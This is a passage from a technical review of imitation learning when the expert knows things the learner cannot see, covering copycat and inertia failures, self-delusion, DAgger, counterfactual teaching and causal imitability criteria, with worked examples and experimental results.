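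To test this, they cloned experts in six simulated robot tasks, hiding all velocities but giving the learner two successive frames. They then measured how well a small network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions. For a hopping robot, the squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone, so the clone's actions were much more predictable from its earlier ones. Some cloned running robots never started to run. Even so, the second frame raised the score in five of the six tasks, so history can help even when it encourages the learner to repeat its own actions.

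Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a related fault in simulated driving, which they called the inertia problem. A stopped car in the training data nearly always stays stopped at the next step, so the learner associates low speed with not accelerating and, once stopped, may never start again. The share of trips that failed this way grew as training data increased, and in most conditions 10 hours of demonstrations gave better results than 100. The policy is not given its past actions, but its speedometer reading reflects them. Consistent with this, *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports the problem mostly in models that receive their own speed or previous commands.

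### Remedies that use only recorded data

The simplest remedy is to hide part of the history at random during training, so that the learner has to use other cues. An earlier driving system hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. Wen and colleagues tried a version of this method, and it did worse than ordinary cloning with history in five of their six tasks.

Their method trains a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns to prevent this. The second network also receives the current action, so the policy loses only information about the previous action that it doesn't need to predict the current one. Average reward rose from 592 to 1,296 for a walking robot and from 293 to 1,086 for a hopping one, roughly matching or beating DAgger with 100 expert queries. The experts scored 2,428 and 1,780, respectively.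 With images as input, the gain was not yet significant.

Prediction error was a bad guide to these gains. On the hopper, a version of the method with only the second network had about ten times the error of ordinary cloning on held-out data but earned more than twice the reward.

To reduce inertia, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image as well as to drive, which encourages the network to look for visual signs of when to move. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of trips completed rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and Codevilla and colleagues do not regard the method as a final solution. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that a method could cure inertia just by making the car speed up, and so cause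 collisions. Its method tries to identify which learned features cause the expert's actions and drives using only two of them.

Such remedies are also easy to overestimate. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) argue that tests on ordinary driving logs hide copying because the car's future motion in those logs mostly continues its past motion. They built a test that pairs the same second of driving history with different destinations, such as a left turn or a lane change, so that extrapolating the car's motion is not enough.

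### Longer memories in newer robots

Recent work on robot arms found the opposite problem in diffusion policies, which made too little use of their past actions. Many current systems use these policies, which generate a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test of how predictable each action is from the one before. Older policies that output a single best estimate were more predictable than the expert, as copying would suggest, but diffusion policies were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert.

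Torne and colleagues' remedy is almost the reverse of Wen and colleagues' method. They train the policy to reconstruct its past actions along with future ones, and report that this tripled the average success rate of policies with long memories.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the mistake mainly to a shortage of varied histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations cover very few of them. In one simulated task, a robot enters a fixed seven-digit password on buttons that change position, so it has to remember how many it has pressed. Training the network to report that number directly made it more accurate on new expert episodes. On the robot's own episodes, its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The policy did better when a separate vision-language model picked out a few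 key moments, such as each button press, and gave it only those. *Workspace Models* (2026) likewise argues that robot data are too scarce for a policy to take in its whole history.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained close to 200 policies and found that long histories did much less harm than earlier papers had claimed. With little data, long histories hurt performance on several tasks, but the harm shrank with more demonstrations and depended heavily on the network design. In one task, the robot had to push a block to the centre and then return it to the side it came from. Long-history policies that managed the pushing usually chose the correct side, which suggests that the failures were in pushing rather than remembering.

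As part of their recipe, Torne and colleagues train the image-processing layers on short histories and then freeze them. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing helped, while Sobol Mark and colleagues found that it did substantial harm. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) also reports that adding history improved the fit to the data but could worsen performance. It leaves open whether the policies were copying past actions or were more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs.

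### Which of these failures come from hidden information?

The bandit problem is the clearest case of self-delusion. The learners applied the two formulas exactly, so the difference cannot be due to too little data or a badly trained network.

In the traffic light example, by contrast, the learner can see the light, and the robot's history includes the number of buttons pressed. These failures come from causal confusion or too few examples, so penalties on copying and extra demonstrations can help.

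The stalled cars are harder to classify because the experiment doesn't separate two possible explanations. Codevilla and colleagues blame a biased dataset, but the cause could also be that the learner lacked information the expert had. The expert knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, while the learner had one camera image and its speed. If the expert sometimes stopped for something outside the camera's view, a speed of zero was a real clue that the road was blocked. A learner that stopped by mistake would then take its own zero speed as a sign that the road was blocked.

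Swamy and colleagues prove that latching can persist without interaction, so they doubt that remedies based only on recordings can come with strong guarantees. Suppressing past actions is not enough when the expert knows something hidden from the learner. In the bandit problem, for example, a learner that forgets which arm it pulled cannot learn anything from the failure. It has to remember its action without treating it as evidence of what the expert knows, but the recordings contain only the expert's actions.

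## When do memory and interaction close the gap?

A learner with memory can eventually do as well as a better-informed expert if the hidden fact stays fixed, later observations reveal it, and the learner has time to undo its early mistakes. Memory alone is not enough, because the learner may fall into self-delusion. It also has to train on histories that its own actions produced, with corrections from either the expert or the environment.

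### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a procedure they call counterfactual teaching. Each training episode starts with a randomly drawn context that only the expert sees. At every step, the learner assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, samples an action from those probabilities, and takes it. The expert then names the action it would have taken in the same situation. The learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the expert's action. The episode continues from the learner's action, and the expert's answer does not enter the learner's memory.

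This teaches the correct belief because the learner picks its actions without knowing the context. In the five-armed bandit from the previous section, the expert favours the best arm, so arm 3 is the best arm in a third of the recordings that begin with a failed pull of arm 3.

Now suppose an untrained learner picks the first arm at random in 10,000 episodes. It pulls arm 3 in 2,000 of them, and arm 3 is the best arm in 400 of those. The pull fails in 100 of the 400 and in 1,200 of the other 1,600. Arm 3 is therefore the best arm in 100 of the 1,300 failed pulls, so the correct belief after a failure is 8%. The expert names arm 3 in about 14% of those 1,300 cases and each other arm in about 22%, so a learner that fits these answers tends to try a different arm. A learner trained on the recordings would return to arm 3 27% of the time, more often than it would choose any other arm.

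The same argument works for longer histories. Under counterfactual teaching, a history occurs in context $\theta$ with probability

$$P(\theta)\prod_t \pi_L(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid\theta,a_t).$$

The learner's own factors $\pi_L(a_t\mid h_t)$ are the same in every context, so they cancel when we compare one context with another, leaving the posterior that treats past actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues prove that the learner converges to the expert's actions averaged over this posterior if the model can represent that policy.

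DAgger follows nearly the same steps, but its purpose is to train the learner in situations the expert never reaches. A learner that could predict the expert perfectly would have little use for it. Ortega and colleagues point out that when the context is hidden, even a fully flexible model needs the expert's answers. DAgger also differs slightly in practice, because it adds the learner's episodes to the original demonstrations, in which past actions really were evidence of the context. Some bias therefore remains in the early rounds and fades as the learner's episodes accumulate.

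The original case for DAgger has since weakened. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic loss can match DAgger's dependence on episode length if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, the expert never randomises, and the same policy applies at every step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall as a share of the possible reward did not grow with episode length. A learner that lacks the context cannot represent the expert's policy, so the proof does not apply to it and it may still need interaction.

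A network that is too small can't represent the expert's policy either. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) give an interactive algorithm for this case. It requires only that the learner can represent the expert's value function, meaning the return to expect from each action if the expert takes over afterwards. They prove that no method using only recordings can succeed under that assumption alone. In their experiments, the algorithm's advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Their learner sees the full state, so the result does not cover hidden information, but here too the benefit of interaction appears when exact copying is impossible.

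### What the history has to reveal

Swamy and colleagues analyse a context $c$ that is drawn at the start of an episode and then stays fixed. The expert's policy is $\pi_E(a\mid s,c)$ and the learner's is $\pi_L(a\mid h)$. They judge the learner by the average imitation gap per step,

$$\mathrm{AIG}(\pi_L,T)=\frac{1}{T}\big(J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_L)\big),$$

where $J$ is the undiscounted expected return over $T$ steps. The learner succeeds if this average goes to zero as the episode gets longer, whatever it loses at the beginning.

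Their main condition is asymptotic realisability, which has two parts. The first is that a long history can stand in for the context. Let $f(s,a,c)$ be any candidate for the expert's value function. There must be a substitute $\tilde f(h,a)$ that uses only the history and eventually gives the same values:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\;\sup_{\pi,a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,c}\big[f(s_T,a,c)-\tilde f(h_T,a)\big]=0.$$

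The second part is that some policy available to the learner uses the history well enough that its error at step $t$, $\epsilon(t)$, goes to zero. The error measures how much the learner's choices differ from the expert's in ways that could affect value. The error can be large at first, so the condition is weaker than the usual assumption that the learner can copy the expert exactly.

Recoverability concerns the price of a mistake. It is the quantity $u$ from DAgger's guarantee, the most that one wrong action can cost, taken here over all candidate value functions:

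$$u=\sup_{s,a,c,f}\Big|f(s,a,c)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_E(\cdot\mid s,c)}\big[f(s,a',c)\big]\Big|.$$

It is small for a robot that stumbles and regains its balance, but can be as large as the whole remaining episode for a robot that falls downstairs.

### Eventual error and accumulated error

Swamy and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run average gap for each of three kinds of training. One of these, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations and trains the learner by trial and error to earn as much of it as the expert does. It needs access to the environment or a simulator, but no further answers from the expert. The bounds below omit constant factors, and $\epsilon(\infty)$ is the error that remains late in the episode.

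| Training | Where the error counts | Bound on the long-run average gap |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger and counterfactual teaching | On the learner's own histories | $u\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | In the difference between the learner's and the expert's rewards | $\epsilon_{\text{rew}}(\infty)$ |
| Behavioural cloning | On the expert's histories | $\sum_t \epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ |

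For cloning, the sum also includes a term for the time the history takes to reveal the context.

The difference arises because, in interactive training, the learner continues the episode after its own mistakes, and the expert's answers cover the histories that result. Each mistake therefore loses the learner at most $u$ points, and the average gap is at most $u$ times the average error. If $u$ is 2 and the learner errs at each of the first 50 steps and never again, it loses at most 100 points. Over 10,000 steps, that averages at most 0.01 points per step, and the average keeps shrinking as the episode continues.

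Cloning measures the learner's error only after the expert's actions. Training does not limit what the learner does after its own mistakes, so a single early mistake can spoil all $T$ steps. Each error is therefore multiplied by $T$, and averaging over the steps divides the total by $T$. This leaves a plain sum of the errors, in which early errors count in full however large $T$ is.

Swamy and colleagues use a walk along a cliff to show that cloning's bound can't be improved in general. At step $t$ the learner steps off with probability $1/(t+1)$, and after a fall it earns nothing more. Its error goes to zero, but the sum of the errors, $1/2+1/3+1/4+\dots$, grows without limit. Their proof overstates the gap because it adds up the losses as if the learner could fall more than once, but the conclusion still holds when this is corrected. The probability of still being on the cliff after $t$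 steps is $1/(t+1)$, so if an episode has 1,000 steps worth one point each, the learner earns only about seven points on average.

The cliff example has no hidden context, and neither a cloned nor an interactive learner can recover from a fall. The difference between the two methods is clearer in a bandit problem with five arms, where the expert always pulls the right one. On the expert's histories, a cloned learner misses the right arm 80% of the time at the first step and never afterwards, because it has seen what the expert pulled, so its errors add up to 0.8. Acting alone, it pulls an arm at random, treats that pull as proof that the arm is right, and repeats it for the whole episode. It is wrong in 80% of episodes, so its average gap per step is also 0.8, the most that the bound allows. Each wrong pull loses only one point, and a learner with the correct posterior would soon stop making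 them.

### Phase transitions in the bandit

Swamy and colleagues tested a noisier version of this problem. The learner pulls one of five arms at each step and gets a plus or a minus indicating whether the arm was right, but this signal is sometimes wrong. They varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the signal was wrong, then measured each learner's accuracy after 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 trials. The learner that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert at every setting except when the signal was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The learner that treated its actions as if the expert had chosen them matched the expert at some settings and failed completely at others, with sharp boundaries between them. In one failing case it was right a fifth of the time, the same as guessing.

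A rough calculation shows why the boundary is sharp. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time and pulls each wrong arm 5% of the time. Each time a deluded learner repeats a wrong arm, its own action multiplies the odds of that arm against the right one by 16, while the feedback mostly lowers them. If 5% of signals are wrong, the feedback divides the odds by about 14 per pull on average, and belief in the wrong arm keeps growing. If 4% are wrong, it divides them by about 19, and the learner eventually gives the arm up. Over 2,000 pulls, either outcome becomes nearly certain, so testing a cloned policy at 4% noise would not reveal the failure at 5%. The calculation ignores occasional pulls of other arms, which move the threshold a little.

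Both learners in this experiment computed their beliefs exactly from known probabilities. The results therefore compare two ways of interpreting past actions but don't show whether a trained network would find the right one.

### Running at a hidden speed

Swamy and colleagues trained networks on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each episode had a randomly chosen target speed, which the expert knew. In HalfCheetah, the learner saw only whether it was running above or below the target. In Ant, the target was hidden from the learner for the first 200 steps and then revealed. The expert scored 560 in HalfCheetah and 300 in Ant. The researchers trained learners with cloning and with DAgger, each with and without a history of the last five states and four actions.

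History made cloning worse on average in both tasks. DAgger did not decline sharply, and by the end of the episode it predicted the expert's actions better with history than without. When the target appeared in Ant, every method's error fell, but DAgger's fell the most.

These results agree with the theory but are modest evidence for it. They come from four training runs, and five steps are too few to test a long memory. The methods used similar amounts of computing but very different amounts of data. Cloning used 25 demonstrations, while DAgger started with the same 25 and added 180 labelled episodes in HalfCheetah and 225 in Ant. The extra data may explain some of DAgger's advantage, but not why cloning did worse with history.

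### Why this does not contradict the impossibility proofs

Other researchers have proved that a hidden cause of the expert's actions can make imitation impossible. Those proofs rely on a cause that leaves no usable trace in what the learner sees, such as a taxi passenger's unspoken destination. Swamy and colleagues instead assume a context that persists and keeps affecting later observations, such as the weight of a robot's load, which the robot feels at every step.

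The assumption also excludes problems where the learner must seek out information. In the formula above, the history must reveal the context under every policy the learner might adopt. In Tiger Door, a learner that never presses the button finds out where the hazard is only by walking into it, so the theorem does not apply. For the bandit, the proof has the learner occasionally pull an unintended arm, which guarantees feedback on every arm. Frozen Lake also violates recoverability, because the only direct evidence of weak ice is falling through it.

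Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over a very long episode. It sets no limit on how many mistakes the learner makes at the start or how long they continue. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that needs 200 steps to work out its load in a task that lasts 100, and a doctor treating one patient can't offset early errors with later successes. The training also needs an expert who can answer questions about the learner's situations, or an environment in which the learner can safely practise.

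### Inferring the context without asking the expert

Some later methods need the environment but not the expert's answers. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when ice is likely. A car trained on their recordings without the forecast might use its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

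Their method separates inferring the context from copying the expert. The learner first explores the environment and trains an inference network to summarise the hidden fact that best predicts each action's outcome. The learner's exploratory actions carry no information about the context, so the network learns to infer it from the outcomes of those actions. The inference network then estimates the context in each stored demonstration, and a second network learns to predict the expert's action from the current state and that estimate. In deployment, the learner updates its estimate after every step and acts as the expert would if the estimate were correct.

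In the five-armed bandit, Vuorio and colleagues found that this method closely matched the policy that treats past actions as interventions, while ordinary cloning with memory matched the deluded policy. They also tested three control tasks with hidden contexts: a lunar lander whose left and right engines might be swapped, HalfCheetah with a hidden target speed, and Ant with a hidden goal. Cloning with memory did much worse than a learner that was told the context. A shortage of demonstrations can't explain this, because new expert data was generated throughout training. DAgger came close to the informed learner in all three tasks, and the new method matched DAgger in two and nearly matched it in Ant. The researchers had added randomness to the environments to make the learner more inclined to treat the expert's actions as evidence, so these results don't show how badly cloning would do elsewhere.

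Inverse reinforcement learning did worse than one might expect from its bound. Vuorio and colleagues tested GAIL, a common version that trains the learner against a network that learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. On the lander, GAIL beat cloning but not the new method, and in HalfCheetah and Ant it did worse than cloning. The bound guarantees a small gap only if training succeeds in matching the expert's rewards, and this kind of training is often unstable.

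The new method still needs a fixed context, demonstrations that cover enough situations, and plenty of practice in the environment. It also is not designed to identify the context as quickly as possible. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* addresses this by having the learner infer which rewards could explain the demonstrations, so that it can plan its own exploration.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* allows the hidden state to change during an episode and uses only recordings. Its method removes the effect of noise that the expert did not know about, such as a gust of wind, by assuming that the noise adds to the action and dies out after a known number of steps. But its target policy is the expert's average action given a recorded history, which includes the expert's own past actions, so removing the noise does not by itself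 prevent self-delusion.

Vuorio and colleagues also prove that a learner can learn the correct policy for a fixed context from recordings alone, under the strong assumption that each recording is endless and includes every action in every state infinitely often. Each recording then shows what every action does in that context and how the expert behaves. A new learner can compare the results of its own actions with each recording and copy the expert in the recordings that fit best. The noisy bandit expert meets this condition if it plays for long enough, because it sometimes pulls every arm. An expert who always opens the box with the prize doesn't meet it, because no recording shows what happens when someone opens the other box.

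## What can be learned from recorded behaviour alone?

A learner can imitate the expert from recordings alone if its inputs account for every hidden influence that links the expert's action to the result. Recordings are sometimes enough even when the inputs miss some of these influences, because the recordings contain information about the results. Both cases depend on assumptions about what causes what, and only some of these assumptions can be tested with the recordings.

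### Why a log cannot replace the expert's answers

Interactive training requires the expert's response to whatever the learner does. Ortega and colleagues point out that a log cannot provide this once the learner departs from the recorded action, because no other recording is known to share the same hidden context.

Keeping only the episodes in which the learner happened to pick the recorded action brings self-delusion back. In the five-armed bandit described earlier, an arm that the learner pulls at random is the best one 20% of the time. Among the recordings in which the expert pulled the same arm, it is the best one 60% of the time, because the expert often had a reason to pull it. The filter therefore leaves the learner with the same biased sample as ordinary cloning.

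Ortega and colleagues conclude that the learner needs some hypotheses about the hidden variable. In 2021 they called building such hypotheses into this kind of training an open problem. Causal graphs are one way to state these hypotheses.

### The missing tail light

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. It includes unrecorded variables, sometimes as a two-headed arrow between the variables they affect. In the underlying model, each variable is a function of the variables with arrows into it and some independent randomness. Putting the learner in the expert's place means replacing the function that sets the action and leaving the others unchanged. This is written $do(\pi)$, which is like $do(a)$ but with a policy instead of a fixed action.

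Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example based on drone footage of motorway traffic. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions, $Z$, and the driver's acceleration, $X$. It does not show the tail light of the car in front, $L$, which the driver watches. The quality of the driving, $Y$, depends on all three and is also unrecorded. In the simplest version, every variable is 0 or 1:

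$$L=Z\oplus U,\qquad X=Z\oplus\neg L,\qquad Y=X\oplus Z\oplus L.$$

$\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and $\neg$ swaps 0 and 1. $Z$ and $U$ are independent fair coin flips, so their four combinations are equally likely.

| Speeds and positions $Z$ | Hidden cause $U$ | Tail light $L$ | Driver's action $X$ | Score $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
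| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The driver always scores 1. In the footage, the driver accelerates half the time whether $Z$ is 0 or 1, so a perfect clone does the same. Substituting the first equation into the third gives $Y=X\oplus U$, so the score is 1 only when the action is the opposite of $U$. The driver can work out $U$ from the tail light, but the learner can't infer $U$ from the footage before acting. The clone therefore scores 0.5 on average, as does every other policy that uses only $Z$.

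This example is limited in what it can prove, because the clone does worse than the driver but as well as the best feasible policy. The whole gap therefore comes from missing information, whereas in Frozen Lake most of the gap came from copying.

### Imitability and the π-backdoor criterion

Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if someone who knows only the graph and the recordings can compute a policy $\pi$ with

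$$P(y\mid do(\pi);M)=P(y;M)\quad\text{for every model } M \text{ consistent with the graph.}$$

The learner has to reproduce the expert's whole distribution of results without knowing which results are good. By this strict standard, the expert's performance on Frozen Lake is not imitable because no feasible policy can match it, even though walking round the shore is still a sensible policy.

The test for imitability is the π-backdoor criterion. It uses the causal graph without the arrows that leave the action $X$, so any remaining association between $X$ and $Y$ comes from causes they share. A set of inputs $Z$ meets the criterion if fixing its values blocks every remaining path between $X$ and $Y$. Fixing a variable blocks a path if the variable is a link in a chain or a common cause. If two arrows on the path meet at the variable, fixing it opens the path instead, because two independent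 causes become related once their joint effect is known.

In the motorway example, nothing in the footage blocks the path from the action back to the tail light and on to the score. If the tail light did not affect the score, speeds and positions would be enough, even though the driver would still be reacting to the light.

The criterion is sufficient because of a short calculation. If $Z$ blocks every path, then once $z$ is fixed, the expert's choice of $x$ gives no further information about the hidden causes of the result. The recorded frequencies $P(y\mid x,z)$ therefore still hold when the learner chooses $x$. A learner that clones $P(x\mid z)$ gets

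$$P(y\mid do(\pi))=\sum_{x,z}P(z)\,\pi(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid x,z)=\sum_{x,z}P(z)\,P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid x,z)=P(y).$$

Zhang and colleagues use worst-case models to show that the criterion is also necessary. If a path stays open whatever inputs the learner uses, one can build a model in which a coin flip affects both the expert's action and the result through that path. The score is 1 when the action matches the coin. The expert always matches it, and the learner does so half the time. Since this model is consistent with the graph, no policy can match the expert's score in every model consistent with the graph. In a less extreme model with the same graph, cloning might do almost as well as the expert.

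### Choosing the inputs

The criterion holds if the learner sees everything that the expert's action depends on, and this is the usual justification for behavioural cloning. But a learner can sometimes do without one of the expert's senses. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner with no microphone. If the learner's cameras cover the front, back and sides, it can work out from the other cars when a horn would sound and match the driver exactly. Without the side cameras, its score in their example drops from 1 to 0.5.

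Extra inputs can make imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues add a car in the left lane to the motorway example. Its driver brakes in response to the same tail light and also to the weather. The weather affects the score but not the expert's action. A clone that uses the left-hand car's braking as an input will therefore react indirectly to the weather.

A test of this used real motorway recordings, modified to fit the graph. The total difference between the learner's distribution of scores and the expert's was 0.0018 when the learner used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 when it also used the left-hand car's braking.

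### When the recorded results can help

Imitability is different from identifiability, a standard idea in causal inference. The effect of a policy is identifiable if the graph and the recordings determine the result the policy would achieve. Neither property implies the other. For example, a learner with all the expert's inputs can match the expert even if nobody recorded the score, but then nobody can compute how well either performs.

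The reverse can happen when the action affects the result only through a recorded intermediate step $W$, while a hidden cause influences both the action and the result. If the log includes the results, the front-door formula then gives the effect of every action:

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_w P(w\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(y\mid w,x')\,P(x').$$

The first factor measures how the action changes $W$. The inner sum measures how $W$ changes the result, averaged over the expert's usual actions so that the hidden cause does not distort the comparison. All these effects are identifiable, but the graph alone cannot guarantee that a policy matching the expert exists, because the expert may be using the hidden cause.

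The actual numbers in the recordings can still show that a match exists. Zhang and colleagues give an example with

$$X=U_X\oplus U_Y,\qquad W=X\oplus U_W,\qquad Y=W\oplus U_Y,$$

where $U_X$ and $U_Y$ are each 1 with probability 0.9 and $U_W$ is 1 with probability 0.1. The expert gets a good result 82% of the time. The front-door formula shows that always choosing action 0 also gives 82%, so the learner can match the expert with a fixed action. A clone that reproduced the expert's frequencies, with action 0 in 82% of cases, would get a good result only about 70% of the time.

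If the recordings omit the results, the learner may be able to use a surrogate, a recorded variable through which all of the action's influence on the result passes. The learner looks for a policy that gives the surrogate the same distribution as in the recordings. Suppose the surrogate is a valve that, once hidden causes are accounted for, opens 20% of the time after one action and 80% of the time after the other. If the valve is open in half of the recordings, the learner should choose each action half the time. In a test that used images of handwritten digits as the intermediate step, the learner's distribution of results differed from the expert's by 0.0634 with this approach, compared with 0.1900 for cloning.

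These fixes need more than a record of behaviour. When the log also contains results and the effects of actions are identifiable, the learner does not have to imitate the expert and can look for actions that do better than the expert's.

### Several actions in a row

Sequences of actions are harder to imitate because the learner's early mistakes change what it sees later, although they are sometimes also easier because a later action can undo an earlier mistake.

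Suppose a driver hears on the radio which of two roads is closed and moves into the lane for the open one. A sign further on shows the closure, and the driver then takes the exit that goes with the lane. Choosing the exit by the lane and choosing it by the sign both fit the recordings perfectly. But a learner without a radio has to pick a lane at random. If it learns to go by the lane, it takes the wrong exit half the time, because its lane no longer reflects what was on the radio. It is always right if it learns to go by the sign and still has time to change lanes.

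Kumor and colleagues' sequential π-backdoor criterion covers such cases. It checks the actions from last to first, each in a graph where the learner's rules have already replaced the expert's later actions. An action passes if the chosen inputs block every path between it and the result once the arrows leaving the action are removed. It also passes if it no longer influences the result. The choice of lane fails the first test but passes the second once the exit depends only on the sign. If the sign stood beyond the exit, the sequence would not be imitable.

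As with a single action, the criterion is necessary and sufficient when only the graph is known. The number of possible input sets grows exponentially, but Kumor and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a valid choice in polynomial time if one exists.

They also measured how much the choice of inputs matters in less contrived models. For each of four small graphs, they drew 10,000 models at random and compared the expert's average result with the clone's. On a graph where a later action can repair an earlier one, cloning from all available inputs left an average gap of 0.26 percentage points. With the inputs that the criterion selects, the gap was 0.04 points, about the size of the sampling error. The bias is real but far smaller than the 50-point gap in the exclusive-or examples. When the criterion fails, the clone is therefore not guaranteed to match the expert's average result, but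 the failure is a poor guide to the size of the loss in a typical case.

### Robots in a hidden wind

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the sequential criterion to simulated robots. Computing the input sets for a 2,000-step episode took 4.1 hours, and the sets grew with every step. To avoid this, the paper assumes that hidden influences reach back only a fixed number of steps and that the same causal structure repeats throughout the episode. The algorithm can then solve only a short stretch, which takes seconds, and reuse the answer as a sliding window. Windows of one to ten steps worked best.

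In the main test, an ant-like robot walks through a maze in a hidden wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, while the learner has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. The criterion excludes the compass, but ordinary methods use all the inputs, including the compass. The researchers changed the wind's distribution between training and testing. They ran similar tests with a humanoid robot, hidden tremors and a vibration sensor.

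The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal. Causal cloning is behavioural cloning without the misleading sensor. Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn also leave out that sensor, but they learn values by trial and error in the environment. SQIL gives a reward of 1 to each step in the demonstrations and 0 to each of the learner's own steps. IQ-Learn looks for values that would explain the expert's behaviour.

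| Maze | Expert | Ordinary cloning | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Only the two cloning columns show what can be learned from recordings alone. In the ant mazes, removing one sensor takes cloning from complete failure to most of the expert's success. Causal cloning falls further behind the expert as the tasks get longer, because choosing the right inputs does not prevent errors from compounding. The differences in the last row are too small to rank the methods.

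The size of the benefit depends on how badly the wind disturbs the compass. At 15% of the full disturbance, ordinary cloning reached the goal in 47.7% of attempts on the medium ant maze. The ordinary versions of the three interactive methods reached it in about 80%, close to the rate for their causal versions. When the wind followed the same distribution as in the demonstrations, the ordinary interactive methods did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes slightly better, so an engineer who tested only under those conditions would see no reason to drop the compass.

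These results are better evidence for leaving out unreliable inputs than for exact imitation. The learner cannot observe the robot's orientation, and Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that this violates the full imitability condition. The learner succeeds because its other sensors are usually good enough for navigation.

### Noise that the expert doesn't see either

The methods so far deal with causes that the expert responds to. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* also considers noise that affects the recorded actions without the expert's knowledge. In one of its examples, airline pricing, experts set a profit margin using what they know about the season and coming events, but the recorded price also includes operating costs that they did not know at the time. The learner should infer what it can about the season and ignore the effect of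 the costs.

The method relies on instrumental variables, a standard tool in economics. Suppose a hidden cause affects both $X$ and $Y$, so a plain regression misestimates the effect of $X$ on $Y$. An instrument is a third variable that changes $X$, has no connection to the hidden cause, and affects $Y$ only through $X$. Changes in $Y$ that go along with the instrument must then come from changes in $X$.

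In imitation, the instrument is the older part of the history. The method assumes that the recorded action is

$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u_t)+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $u_t$ is what the expert privately knows and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with an average of zero. It also assumes that noise from $k$ or more steps ago is unrelated to the present noise. The target is $\pi_h(h_t)$, the expert's average intended action given the history. A plain regression of actions on histories gives $\pi_h(h_t)$ plus the average noise given the history, which isn't zero, because recent states carry traces of the same noise. Histories that stop $k$ steps earlier carry no such traces, so the correct policy satisfies

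$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t-\pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\big]=0.$$

The algorithm, DML-IL, first fits a model that generates the latest $k$ steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on the generated histories instead of the recorded ones, which breaks the link between the recent history and the noise.

Over $T$ steps, the imitation gap is at most $T^2(c\,\epsilon\,\nu+2\delta)$, where $\epsilon$ is the remaining error in the equation above, $\nu$ is larger when the instrument is weaker, and $c$ measures how sensitive the noise distribution is to small shifts. $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge the history fails to reveal. More data can shrink $\epsilon$ but not $\delta$. If each of 100 steps is worth at most one point, the bound is uninformative once $\delta$ reaches 0.005, because the $\delta$ term alone is then $2\times0.005\times100^2=100$ points, the largest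 gap possible.

The experiments gave better results than the bound would suggest. The researchers trained on 40 recordings of 500 steps each in a simulated ticket-pricing task, where demand changed about every 30 steps. DML-IL came closest to the expert, while cloning did little better than random actions, whether or not it used the history. A method that removed the noise but ignored the expert's private knowledge performed between the two. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL lost its advantage over that method, because a history that stopped 20 steps earlier revealed little about current demand. DML-IL also did best on three simulated robots with a hidden, changing target speed.

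All these tests were designed to satisfy the method's assumptions. In practice, one generally cannot confirm the value of $k$ from the data, although independence tests can expose some bad choices. According to the paper, the method also suits healthcare poorly, because hidden influences there are rarely just added to the action.

### Treatment records with missing reasons

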